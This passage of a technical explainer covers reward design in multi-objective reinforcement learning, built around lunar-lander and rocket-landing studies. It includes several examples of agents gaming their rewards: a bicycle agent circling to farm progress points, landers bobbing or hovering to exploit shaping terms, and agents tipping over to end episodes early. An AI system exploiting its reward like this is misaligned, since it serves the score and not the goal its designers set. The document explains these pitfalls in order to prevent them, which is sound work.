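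The disadvantage is that shortfalls, unlike rewards, can't be added up frame by frame. Suppose the ideal is (3, 3), and an agent earns (0, 3) on one frame and (3, 0) on the next. Its total is (3, 3), so it has no shortfall. But with equal weights of 0.5, each frame alone has a worst shortfall of 1.5, and these add up to 3. Most reinforcement-learning methods rely on splitting a return into the reward now and the return still to come. That split fails for the worst shortfall because the value of saving fuel now depends on how the landing has gone so far.

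### Tossing a coin between P and R

An operator who wants a compromise can instead toss a coin before each landing, flying P on heads and R on tails. Over many landings, the average is (5, 5), which is better than Q on both goals. Q is therefore not on the Pareto front when random choices are allowed, so the weighted sum's failure to select it is not a flaw.

The argument holds generally, because tossing a weighted coin between two policies gives any average on the straight line between them, which fills in every dent. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that, for discounted returns, the achievable averages form a solid shape with flat faces and no dents. Policies with no randomness can reach all its corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the matching result for long-run average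 costs. It also shows that a policy needs to choose randomly in only one state to reach an average on the edge between two neighbouring corners.

A designer can use linear weights to find the corner policies, then mix those policies to get everything in between. However, the weights don't determine the mixture. At a weight of 0.5, P, R and every mixture of them have the same weighted sum, so the designer has to choose the probability of using each policy separately.

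The counterargument is that no single landing scores (5, 5). Each one either reaches the centre using a lot of fuel or misses it using little. A team with only one spacecraft therefore can't get the average result. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a doctor who picked their medicine at random, however good the results were across all patients.

The two sides of this argument are averaging at different stages. Let G be the list of scores from one landing, and u the rule that turns the list into a single number. There are two quantities a designer might want to maximise:

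utility of the average return = u(average of G)

average utility of each return = average of u(G)

The research literature calls these "scalarised expected returns" and "expected scalarised returns". Here is how they rank Q and the coin toss when u is the worst shortfall with equal weights, so that lower is better:

| Policy | Average scores | Worst shortfall of the average | Average of each landing's worst shortfall |
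|---|---|---|---|
| Q every time | (4, 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Coin toss between P and R | (5, 5) | 2.5 | 5 |

The coin toss scores higher if we take the utility of the average return, but Q scores higher if we average the utilities of the individual returns. With a weighted sum, the two methods always agree, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. That is convenient, but it is also why a weighted sum couldn't express the previous section's objection to rewarding a crash for being on the pad.

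Hayes and colleagues explain the choice with the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals make up for late ones, and the commuter should judge the average journey. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be acceptable on its own. A company that flies a hundred cargo landers a year can reasonably judge propellant use by the average. It probably can't judge precision that way, because cargo that lands out of reach is no use to the people waiting for it.

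When the middle policy has a 3.5 per cent crash rate, a coin toss between the careful and tight policies is better. It fires for 80 frames on average and has a 3 per cent chance of a crash. This holds even for a team that flies only once, provided the tank holds enough fuel for either policy, because the chance of crashing was already an average. A weighted sum therefore loses nothing useful by missing the middle policy. The objection to mixing is strongest when each landing must be acceptable on several goals at once.

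A designer may also care about single moments. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a car hitting things. Injury rises steeply with the force of one impact, and many gentle bumps don't add up to a violent one, so the utility is applied to each time step before the results are summed. They argue that one problem can need all three treatments at once. In their example, a company assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances over 30-day schedules, and a high dose in one day, the total over a month and the average over many months can each cause a different kind of harm. When they work the example with numbers, different criteria lead to different schedules. A lander could raise the same difficulty if its designer cares about the load on its legs at touchdown, the propellant used in one flight and the fuel bill for the whole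 programme.

### How many trade-offs training finds

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested these methods on Deep Sea Treasure, a problem with a concave front. An agent steers a submarine across a small grid to one of ten treasures. The more valuable treasures are further away, and the agent loses a point for each step. The quickest route to each treasure is one optimal trade-off, so the front has ten points.

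The researchers used a form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each state. They trained it separately for 11 weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, once with linear weights and once with Chebyshev scalarisation. They compared both with Pareto Q-learning, which keeps all the undominated estimates instead of combining them. They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

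| Method | Trade-offs found, of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev scalarisation | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| Complete front | 10 | 801.8 |

Linear weights produced only the two ends of the front, the nearest treasure and the furthest, as expected from the front's geometry. The other nine weight settings produced no new solutions.

Hypervolume is a standard measure of how good a set of trade-offs is. With two goals, it is the area of the outcomes that the set dominates, measured from a fixed poor result. The two extreme trade-offs alone cover 97 per cent of the full area, so someone who looked only at hypervolume could easily miss that every compromise was absent.

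Chebyshev scalarisation did much worse than expected from its theory, probably because it scored each action by the worst shortfall in estimated future return and ignored what the agent had already earned. Shah and Jeewa note that Chebyshev scalarisation isn't guaranteed to end up on the Pareto front. They also saw both weighted methods find trade-offs during training and then lose them.

The other problem, Four-Room, has three goals, one for each kind of shape the agent can collect. With 64 weight settings, linear weights found 12 distinct trade-offs and Chebyshev scalarisation found 9. Linear weights also had the larger hypervolume, 71.4 against 49. Nobody knows the complete front for this problem, so it isn't clear how many trade-offs both methods missed. Chebyshev scalarisation evidently isn't a safe default, even though it can find trade-offs that linear weights can't.

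Pareto Q-learning couldn't run on Four-Room because its table would have been too large. The table would also be too large for the lander, whose positions, speeds and angle vary continuously.

The experiment also doesn't show how often real control problems have dents. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi et al., 2025) trains one policy for animated and robotic characters to work under many different weights. It states that the front in continuous robot control is typically convex, which is encouraging for the lander. However, its working definition of the front includes only outcomes that some set of weights selects, so a policy like Q could never appear on it.

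Dents in the lander's Pareto front seem most likely where it must choose between two plans. A craft that starts far from the pad can fly all the way there or come straight down. Flying halfway uses a good deal of fuel and still misses the pad. Smaller adjustments, such as braking slightly earlier, probably give a smoother trade-off that some choice of weights can reach.

### Whether one number is enough

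These examples bear on a dispute about reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough*, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They wrote that a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and they regarded methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

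In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but reply that weighted combinations leave out too much, including trade-offs in the concave regions of a Pareto front and strict priority orders (covered in a later section). They also argue that an agent with separate rewards can learn about trade-offs it isn't currently using and switch quickly if its users' preferences change. They consider the single reward the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry.

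Most of these researchers also worked on the guide by Hayes and colleagues, so they have long argued for this approach. Their point about changing preferences is convincing, but the reward hypothesis is about what a reward can express, not what is practical to learn. The coin toss makes the concave regions weaker evidence than they look. These regions show that a weighted sum of the goals is sometimes not enough, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum.

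Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a single reward is enough. They start with a person's preferences between gambles. Each possible outcome of a gamble is a history, meaning the full record of what an agent observed and did. They then state five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
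- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some weighted coin toss between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which depends only on that step.

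The first four are the standard conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five if and only if some reward, based only on the agent's latest step, ranks every gamble as those preferences do. The discount factor may vary from step to step. They also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

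To compare policies, they assume that one policy is better than another if people prefer its histories from some length onwards. They also show that the first four conditions alone are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is then the change in the history's utility, much as Lunar Lander's reward is mostly a change in score.

By this test, a team that wants Q has ordinary preferences. Suppose it judges each landing by its worst shortfall. It is indifferent between P and R, considers a coin toss between them no better than either, and ranks Q above P, R and the coin toss. These preferences satisfy independence. A single reward function can express them by giving zero reward until the last frame and then a penalty equal to the landing's worst shortfall. This reward is still one number, though it isn't a weighted sum of precision and fuel.

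No single reward can express the preferences of a team that averages the results on each objective and then judges by the worst shortfall. This team considers P and R equally good, but it ranks a coin toss between them above Q, and Q above either of them. Under any single reward, the average return of the toss lies halfway between the returns of P and R, so it can't be higher than both.

A limit on the crash rate also breaks independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for limits in general. A team might want to burn as little fuel as possible with at most 3 per cent crashes. The careful policy meets the limit and the tight one doesn't, so the team prefers the careful one. The team could then mix each of these policies, by a fair coin toss, with the very cautious policy from the previous section, which fires for 250 frames and crashes in 0.5 per cent of attempts. The mixture with the tight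 policy crashes in 2.75 per cent of attempts and fires for 155 frames on average, while the mixture with the careful policy fires for 175. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the team now prefers the one with the tight policy because it burns less fuel.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) likewise argues that having many goals does not in itself rule out a single reward, but having limits does. A limit may also require a random policy. If only the careful and tight policies were available, the best way to stay within 3 per cent would be to choose between them by a fair coin toss. Under any single reward, some policy without randomness does at least as well as any random one.

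### When the reward has no memory

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion because it sets stricter requirements for the reward. The reward must be Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. It must also use the same states and discount factor as the original problem, and rank every possible policy correctly, including the bad ones.

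When a rule ranks policies by their average returns on several goals, a single reward can reproduce it only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those returns. Except in trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot express maximising the worst-performing goal, counting how many goals reach a threshold, or maximising one goal subject to a limit on another.

Requiring a complete ranking makes a large difference. Skalse and Abate show that a reward can always make a single chosen policy the best, as long as that policy has no randomness and depends only on the current state. For Q, the designer could give a point whenever the agent does what Q would do, but this requires knowing Q in advance, which largely removes the reason for training. Skalse and Abate ask for the full ranking because training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect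 ones correctly.

Many people would choose a certain 5 points over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. To represent this risk aversion, a designer might look for a new reward whose return is a curved function of the old return, so that each extra point counts for less than the last. Skalse and Abate also prove that no Markovian reward does this. The proof assumes that the discount factor is at least 0.5 and that every sequence of states and actions is possible. A suitable reward can exist in a particular environment that rules out many sequences, but designing it takes detailed knowledge of that environment. Silver and his colleagues had listed risk-averse preferences among those a single reward can represent, so the two papers appear to contradict each other.

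Whether a reward can express a task can depend on what the state contains. Suppose a lander passes two boulders and can go left or right of each, and the team wants it to pass them on opposite sides, in either order. Left then right must score more than left then left, so at the second boulder, right must get a higher reward than left. But right then left must also score more than right then right, which requires left to get a higher reward than right. No reward based only on the current boulder and the side chosen there can do both. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows more generally that some tasks have no Markovian reward, and gives efficient methods for determining whether a given task has one and constructing it if so.

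The designer can solve this problem by adding one entry to the state that records which side of the first boulder the craft passed. A similar change handles risk aversion: the state records the return so far, and each reward is the change in that return's utility. Roijers and colleagues warn that recording the past can make the number of states unmanageable. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, note that Markovian rewards became popular largely because they are easy to compute with, so making the reward depend on the past loses some of that convenience. For the lander and policy Q, the state needs only one addition, the running fuel count, which the previous section's bonus for leftover fuel also needs.

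## Helper rewards and discounting

The single reward that makes Q the best policy matches exactly what the team wants. But it stays at zero until the last frame, so an agent can hardly learn from it.

Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing*, trained an agent to land a simulated Mars lander from more than two kilometres up. A good landing had to be within 5 metres of the target, slower than 2 metres per second, upright and not spinning. An untrained agent fires the engines at random, which almost never produces a good landing. If only good landings earned a reward, the agent would never earn one within a realistic number of attempts. The researchers call designing a reward that avoids this problem the most challenging part of their work.

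Even after a lucky landing, a single reward at the end doesn't show which earlier actions helped. Discounting weakens the signal further. In Lunar Lander at γ = 0.99, the reward for a landing 235 frames away is discounted to 0.99²³⁵, or about 9 per cent, of its value.

Shaping rewards, such as the changes in Lunar Lander's score, give the agent frequent feedback. But they also add to the return, so they can change which policy is best.

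### Progress without a charge for retreat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

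Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. Without discounting, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating the round trip and never reaching the goal.

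A lander could do the same thing vertically. The masses and engine strength in *lunar_lander.py* imply that one frame of main-engine fire adds about 0.35 units per second of upward speed, while gravity removes 0.2 per frame. Hovering therefore needs the engine on for about 57 per cent of frames, for an average penalty of about 0.17 points a frame.

Suppose the code awarded 100 points per unit of distance closed, deducted nothing for distance lost, and had no speed or tilt terms. A craft above the pad could drop by 0.4 on the code's distance scale and climb back, switching between free fall and full thrust. Each round trip would take about 2.2 seconds, earn 40 points and lose about 19 to the fuel penalty. Fifteen seconds of this would earn a net of about 140 points, more than the 100 for landing.

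The remedy is to subtract for retreat exactly what the agent earned for progress. In Klassen's example, a step back then loses the extra 3 points, and a round trip loses 2 points overall, just as it did before the designer added the helper reward. Lunar Lander does this too, so each bob would lose 40 points on the climb, leaving only the fuel penalty.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The shaping reward for a step is

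F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

To see what this does to the return, take an episode of three steps and discount each shaping reward as usual:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials in between cancel (the sum telescopes), leaving γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) for an episode of T steps. If the designer sets Φ to zero in every state that ends an episode, only −Φ(first state) remains, which the agent can't change. Every policy's return then shifts by the same constant, so their ranking stays the same. If an episode never ends, the γᵀΦ term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

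Ng and his colleagues also proved that any other helper term based on single steps, unless it just rescales the whole reward, can make the wrong policy best in some environment. A designer may know enough about a particular environment to use such a term safely, but has no general guarantee.

The theorem holds for any potential Φ, so it doesn't help in choosing one. Klassen notes that, under any policy, shaping lowers the expected return from each state s by exactly Φ(s). If Φ equalled the best achievable expected return from every state, the best policy would earn zero on average after shaping, and the reward for the next step would be enough to identify the right action. A good potential is therefore an estimate of the return still to come. In one grid world from the slides, the agent loses 1 point per step and moves in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time, so the estimate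 is minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8.

People sometimes summarise the theorem as saying that a loop earns no shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is too strong, because single steps around a loop can all earn something. Suppose Lunar Lander used the formula above with its score as the potential and γ = 0.99. A craft hovering at a score of −30 would earn

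0.99 × (−30) − (−30) = 0.30 points a frame

Hovering earns no more total shaping reward than landing, even though the shaping reward for each step of hovering exceeds the 0.17 fuel penalty. From the same state, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 30 points either way, and a craft that lands collects them sooner.

Shaping rewards can mislead a half-trained agent even when they leave the best policy unchanged. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) illustrates this with a navigation task in which stepping into lava ends the episode. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. When the agent is halfway to the goal, a step towards it earns at most about 0.12 of shaping reward, while a step into the lava earns 0.5 because the potential jumps to zero when the episode ends. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same shaping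 total, so only the task's own reward separates them, and the best policy is still to avoid the lava.

This may be part of why the method sometimes works poorly in practice. Gaudet and his colleagues knew the theoretical case for using a difference of potentials and tried several "with no success". They instead penalised the gap between the craft's velocity and a target velocity that points at the landing site and shrinks as the craft gets closer. That worked, but there is no guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

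### Two differences in Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander's reward looks like potential-based shaping, but it uses the plain change in score, without γ. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an identity that shows the effect:

score now − score before = (γ × score now − score before) + (1 − γ) × score now

The part in brackets is the harmless form. The remainder is a real reward on every frame unless γ is 1, so the cancellation is exact only without discounting. At γ = 0.99, the remainder equals 1 per cent of the current score. For a craft at the starting height, with a score of −141, this is a penalty of 1.41 points a frame, almost five times the penalty for firing the main engine. At a score of −30, it is 0.30. Training on Lunar Lander with discounting therefore adds an implicit penalty for being far from the pad. This probably helps by discouraging delay, but its size changes with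 γ.

The other difference is that the theorem requires a potential of zero at the end of the episode, whereas Lunar Lander keeps the score the craft had reached just before the last frame. Correcting this would remove the reward for precision. A craft that stopped halfway to the edge of the screen would get its 50 points back on the last frame and earn as much as one at the centre of the pad. The distance term serves both as a helper during the descent and as part of the goal at touchdown. A designer who wants the full guarantee has to separate these roles, using a potential for guidance and a separate penalty for missing the pad, like the one that Simmons and colleagues subtract from the landing reward.

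Small changes in how the code applies a helper term can matter much more. Suppose Lunar Lander gave its 10 points for each leg that touches the ground on every frame instead of once. A craft standing on both legs would earn 20 points a frame for as long as it kept moving enough to avoid coming to rest. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total would be up to 2,000 points, compared with 100 for finishing the landing.

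*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, also warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. Its generated rewards leave out the discount correction, so the paper claims no guarantee for them. A bonus given once for reaching a milestone can't accumulate this way, though it can still change which route scores best.

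### The discount factor as a hidden weight

Even with no helper terms and the same weights, γ affects the balance between goals, because the lander burns fuel now and lands later. Without discounting, the 200-point gap between landing and crashing equals the penalty for 667 frames of main-engine fire. For a lander 235 frames from touchdown, discounting at 0.99 reduces the gap to about 19 points, or 63 frames of firing now. At 0.999, the gap is about 158 points, or 527 frames.

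The choice between landing and hovering shows how far this can go. Hovering forever costs 0.17 / (1 − γ) points in total. Suppose the craft is 50 frames from touchdown and lands with probability p. Ignoring shaping and the fuel for the last second, the attempt is worth

γ⁵⁰ × (100p − 100(1 − p))

At γ = 0.99, hovering forever loses only about 17 points, because discounting gives little weight to fuel burned more than a few seconds from now. A landing attempt that is certain to crash loses 61. Attempting to land is worth more than hovering only if the probability of success, p, is above about 36 per cent.

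| Discount factor | Hovering forever | Certain crash in 50 frames | Chance of landing needed to beat hovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −17 | −61 | 36% |
| 0.995 | −34 | −78 | 28% |
| 0.999 | −172 | −95 | none |

When the discount factor is above about 0.998, even a certain crash scores better than hovering indefinitely. Lunar Lander stops an episode after 1,000 frames, but the craft's state doesn't include the elapsed time, and hovering for 1,000 frames at γ = 0.999 would still lose about 109 points.

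These thresholds are approximate. Counting the fuel for a soft descent raises the 36 per cent threshold to about 41 per cent. The change in score has opposing effects, because the craft gains points as it nears the pad but loses points for speed, and never recovers those if it crashes. Still, early in training, when nearly every attempt fails, an agent with γ = 0.99 has good reason to stay in the air. Somebody who saw this might raise the landing reward or the fuel penalty, even though the cause is γ, which most people think of as part of the training method.

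Gaudet and his colleagues used rewards that were nearly all penalties, so an agent could reduce its total penalty by tipping over and ending the episode early. They added a constant 0.01 points per step to make staying in flight worthwhile. Such a constant changes the ranking of policies, as they intended.

They also found that no single discount factor suited their whole reward. The landing bonus worked best with a high γ, so that it still counted early in the flight, while the shaping terms worked better with a lower one. With one shared γ, adding the landing bonus made the results worse. Performance improved significantly when they discounted the bonus and the rest of the reward at separate rates.

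Separate rates have a theoretical cost, which Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates with procrastination. Each day a person either works or plays. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because future play hardly matters today. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives

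| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the same calculation gives the same answer the next day, so the person plays again and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem isn't specific to these numbers. He considers a combined preference that meets the standard conditions for choosing between gambles, is indifferent between options that are equally good for every goal, and doesn't reverse as time passes. No such preference exists if the goals can have different discount factors, but a weighted sum of their rewards works if they share one. Letting the reward depend on the past solves the problem, and requires adding one number to the state for each goal. In the example, those numbers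 could record how much each goal has already been discounted, so that play on the second day counts for half as much as on the first. The person would then start work as planned.

A lander with two discount factors could put off its descent in the same way if the penalty for starting down shrinks quickly with delay and the landing bonus shrinks slowly. Gaudet and his colleagues don't report this behavior. Their result suggests that separate rates can be worth using in training, but a designer who uses them should check whether the agent keeps postponing its plans.

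### DreamLander's path to the pad

These effects combine in two landing rewards published in late 2026. *DreamLander* (Nehma, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) lands a simulated 15-tonne craft on the Moon from 130 to 150 metres up. Its agent learns a model of the environment and practises inside that model. A landing counts only if it is within 2 metres of the target and slower than 0.3 metres per second.

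| Reward term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reduction in position error | 1.3 |
| Reduction in velocity error | 1.3 |
| Rate of turning | −0.05 |
| Thrust | −0.001 |
| Turning force | −0.3 |
| Landing | +20 |
| Landing upright | a further +50 |
| Crash | −10 |

The reward function also includes a penalty that grows with tilt and another for firing the thrusters while hovering over the landing zone. The paper lists no value for the thruster penalty. The printed formula subtracts the crash weight of −10, which would reward crashes if taken literally, so this is presumably a notation error.

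Counting only the landing and crash terms, attempting an upright landing has a positive expected return once it succeeds one time in eight. The table omits the units needed to calculate the fuel penalty. The craft's torque reaches 3,200 newton-metres, and multiplying that by 0.3 would give a penalty of 960 points a step, so the agent must have trained on scaled values.

The trained agent landed successfully in 92 of 100 runs at its usual target. When Nehma and her colleagues moved the target by 10 metres in one direction and 5 in the other, it succeeded in 81. In the other runs, it touched down too fast 12 times and crashed seven times. The researchers attribute these failures to the agent descending first, hovering close to the ground and then moving sideways to the target, which risks hitting uneven terrain. They expect tuning the reward to remove this behaviour.

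They had already tried to prevent this by giving height a reduced weight of 0.6 in the position error, so that sideways errors count for relatively more. But position enters the reward only as a difference of potentials, again without γ, so its undiscounted total depends on where the craft starts and stops, not on whether it moves sideways first or last. Reweighting the potential can therefore affect the route only through the timing of the rewards, which still favours coming down first. For a craft 140 metres up and 20 metres to one side, a metre of descent earns about 0.99 points and a metre of sideways movement about 0.24. At 5 metres up and 10 metres to one side, sideways movement earns more, at about 1.2 points a metre compared with about 0.36 for descent.

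Further tuning of the same weights may therefore not be enough. A penalty at every step for being low and off target would depend on the path and would reduce the total reward for the slide.

*DreamLander* defines the landing problem as minimising fuel but doesn't report how much fuel was used. The simulated craft's mass stays constant however long the engine burns.

### A rocket that learns in three stages

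*Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (Chowdhury and Joshi, 2026) penalizes its simulated rocket for being close to the ground while far from the pad. The penalty is up to 0.36 points per decision, at 20 decisions a second. The rocket starts 1,000 to 1,500 units to the side of the pad and lands through wind and gusts.

Chowdhury and Joshi change the weights as training proceeds. The agent first learns to fly to a hover point above the pad, then to land softly from nearby, and finally to do the whole flight. The landing stage has two penalties for tilt, each with a weight of 0.3. Both weights drop to zero in the final stage because a rocket has to tilt to travel sideways. When the reward changes after the hover stage, the agent's estimates of future return are no longer valid, so they restart those estimates and hold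 the policy fixed for 100,000 decisions while the agent learns new ones. In the final stage, a fifth of the episodes come from the earlier stages so that the agent doesn't forget them.

The reward for progress is 0.08 points per unit of distance closed. Chowdhury and Joshi acknowledge that this reward telescopes only without discounting and that the theorem doesn't cover it. The identity used for Lunar Lander gives the hidden penalty at their γ of 0.995. The table compares this penalty with other terms for a rocket 1,000 units from the pad, with no sideways speed, firing its engine while tilted 20 degrees towards the pad.

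| Source | Points per decision |
|---|---|
| Charge for thrust | −0.002 |
| Charge for time | −0.015 |
| Hidden charge for distance, from the missing γ | −0.40 |
| Bonus for thrusting towards the pad | +0.148 |

The hidden penalty is 200 times the penalty for thrust. The bonus is about 74 times as large, so at this point in the flight the rocket gains reward by burning fuel.

Unlike *DreamLander*, this study reports fuel use. Successful flights burned an average of 169 units from a tank of 1,000. Even if the main engine used all of that, the thrust penalties would total about 0.56 points, while a good landing adds up to 55. The time penalty totals about 7.8 points over an average flight of 26 seconds, so it probably saves more fuel, since a shorter descent leaves gravity less time to act. Chowdhury and Joshi don't compare their figure with the least fuel the flight could have used, so it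 isn't clear whether 169 units is economical. The tank ran dry in 263 of the 100,000 test flights, and none of those succeeded.

Overall, 96.656 per cent of the test flights landed successfully, with success rates ranging from 98.84 per cent in calm air to 88.07 per cent in the worst weather. All the flights used the same trained policy, so these figures don't measure how much the results of a second training run would differ.

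The definition of success covers position and speed but not tilt, so one rocket counted as successful touched down 50.71 degrees from upright. The final reward for landing falls with tilt, but under the published formula a landing at that angle still earns at least 19 points, while a failed touchdown loses at least 15. Chowdhury and Joshi say they can't determine the exact rate of upright landings from their summary figures. Based on those figures, however, at least 5 per cent of the successful landings were tilted by more than 10 degrees, so at most 91.8 per cent of all flights met the position and speed limits and ended within 10 degrees of upright.

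## Choosing and adjusting the weights

On an average flight, Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket lost at most 0.56 points for thrust, while a good landing added as much as 55 points. The weights alone don't show this imbalance, because each weight's effect depends on the size of the quantity it multiplies. A designer therefore has to measure how much each term contributes to the reward, as well as choose its weight.

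### Setting the weights step by step

The designer first expresses each term in units that keep their meaning when the simulation changes. Lunar Lander penalises fuel use by the frame. At 100 frames a second, continuous firing would lose 30 points a second instead of 15. Doubling the engine's thrust would burn about twice the propellant per frame for the same 0.3 points, which would halve the penalty per kilogram. A fixed penalty per kilogram avoids both problems. Distance penalties are also easier to set in metres than in fractions of a screen.

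Next, the designer runs a few policies, such as the hand-written one and some half-trained ones, and records each term's total per episode and how much it varies. The table shows these figures, calculated for landings between the flags on level ground with the main engine firing for 100 to 200 frames.

| Reward term | Total per landing | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | +121 to +141 | 20 |
| Last frame | +100 | 0 |
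| Legs on the ground | +20 | 0 |
| Main engine | −60 to −30 | 30 |

Distance is the largest term, but every one of these landings earns at least 121 points from it. The fuel term is much smaller but varies more between landings, and a term's variation matters more than its size when choosing between good landings.

Rescaling the terms can make the weights easier to compare. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose reward combines floor area, power consumption and motor effort, so its weights have to convert units as well as express priorities. To address this, a prompt printed in *RDA* (2026) instructs a language model to scale every reward term to between 0 and 1 before weighting it. The designer must then adjust the weights to preserve the original trade-offs. If the designer divides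 the lander's engine frames by 200, for instance, fuel needs a weight of 60 to keep its penalty at 0.3 points a frame.

Automatic rescaling can erase the exchange rates altogether. Training programs commonly estimate how much better each action was than the policy's average, then rescale these estimates to a standard spread. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, point out that doing this separately for each term would remove the terms' relative scale. A 200-point difference between landing and crashing would then count about as much as a 30-point difference in fuel. They divide every term by the same number instead, chosen so that the sum has the standard spread. (The same problem arises with several rewards in language-model training, which a later section covers.)

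Once the units are settled, the exchange rates determine the weights. The earlier rate of 5,000 frames per crash gave a fuel penalty of 0.04 points a frame. If the same team would fire the engine for up to 100 extra frames to land at the centre instead of at a flag 0.2 units away, the weight on the final distance from the centre should be 100 × 0.04 / 0.2 = 20 points per unit. A potential-based helper term can still have a larger weight during the descent, because it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

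After training, the designer judges the policy by its distance from the target in metres, its fuel use and its crash rate, because returns under the old and new weights aren't comparable. Estimating the crash rate takes many test flights. A policy that crashes in 5 per cent of attempts has about an 8 per cent chance of completing fifty landings without a crash, and one that crashes in 1 per cent has about a 60 per cent chance.

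If the outcome is wrong, the designer changes one weight and trains again, because changing several at once makes the result hard to interpret. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 with weights learned from examples of aggressive driving. The weight on overtaking rose from the default 0.5 to about 2.8, and the collision penalty fell from 0.5 to nearly zero. Overtaking attempts stayed at 4.0 a race, while collisions rose from 9.3 to 24. Because both weights changed together, it is unclear from these figures alone whether the larger overtaking weight had any effect.

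### Why doubling a weight doesn't double the result

How far the outcome moves when a weight changes depends on how hard the goal is to improve. Suppose a lander's miss distance is 10.8 divided by the number of frames F that it spends correcting its course. With weight w on distance and a fuel penalty of 0.3 a frame, the points it loses are

w × 10.8 / F + 0.3 × F

This is smallest when F = √(36w). At that point, one more frame of correction would gain about as many points in distance as it loses in fuel.

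| Weight on distance | Frames of correction | Miss distance | Points lost to distance and fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.18 | 36 |
| 200 | 85 | 0.13 | 51 |
| 400 | 120 | 0.09 | 72 |

Doubling the weight reduces the miss by 29 per cent, and halving the miss takes four times the weight. Raising the weight makes the landings more accurate but also increases the points lost, so a designer who watched only the return would think the lander was getting worse.

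When the available policies differ widely, changing a weight has a more abrupt effect. In the earlier example of the careful and tight landers, the careful lander remains the best policy when the fuel penalty doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, but doubling the penalty from 0.15 to 0.3 makes the tight lander best, and it crashes five times as often.

The Gran Turismo experiments show, in a real training problem, that raising a weight can affect one outcome much more than another. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents with three different weights on progress along the track and tested them in 552 cars. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 cut the average lap time from 277.7 to 276.0 seconds, or 0.6 per cent. Raising it from 0.5 to about 7 cut the average to 270.7 seconds, or 2.5 per cent, and reduced the number of cars that failed to complete a lap from 11 to about 1.

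### When to check the weights again

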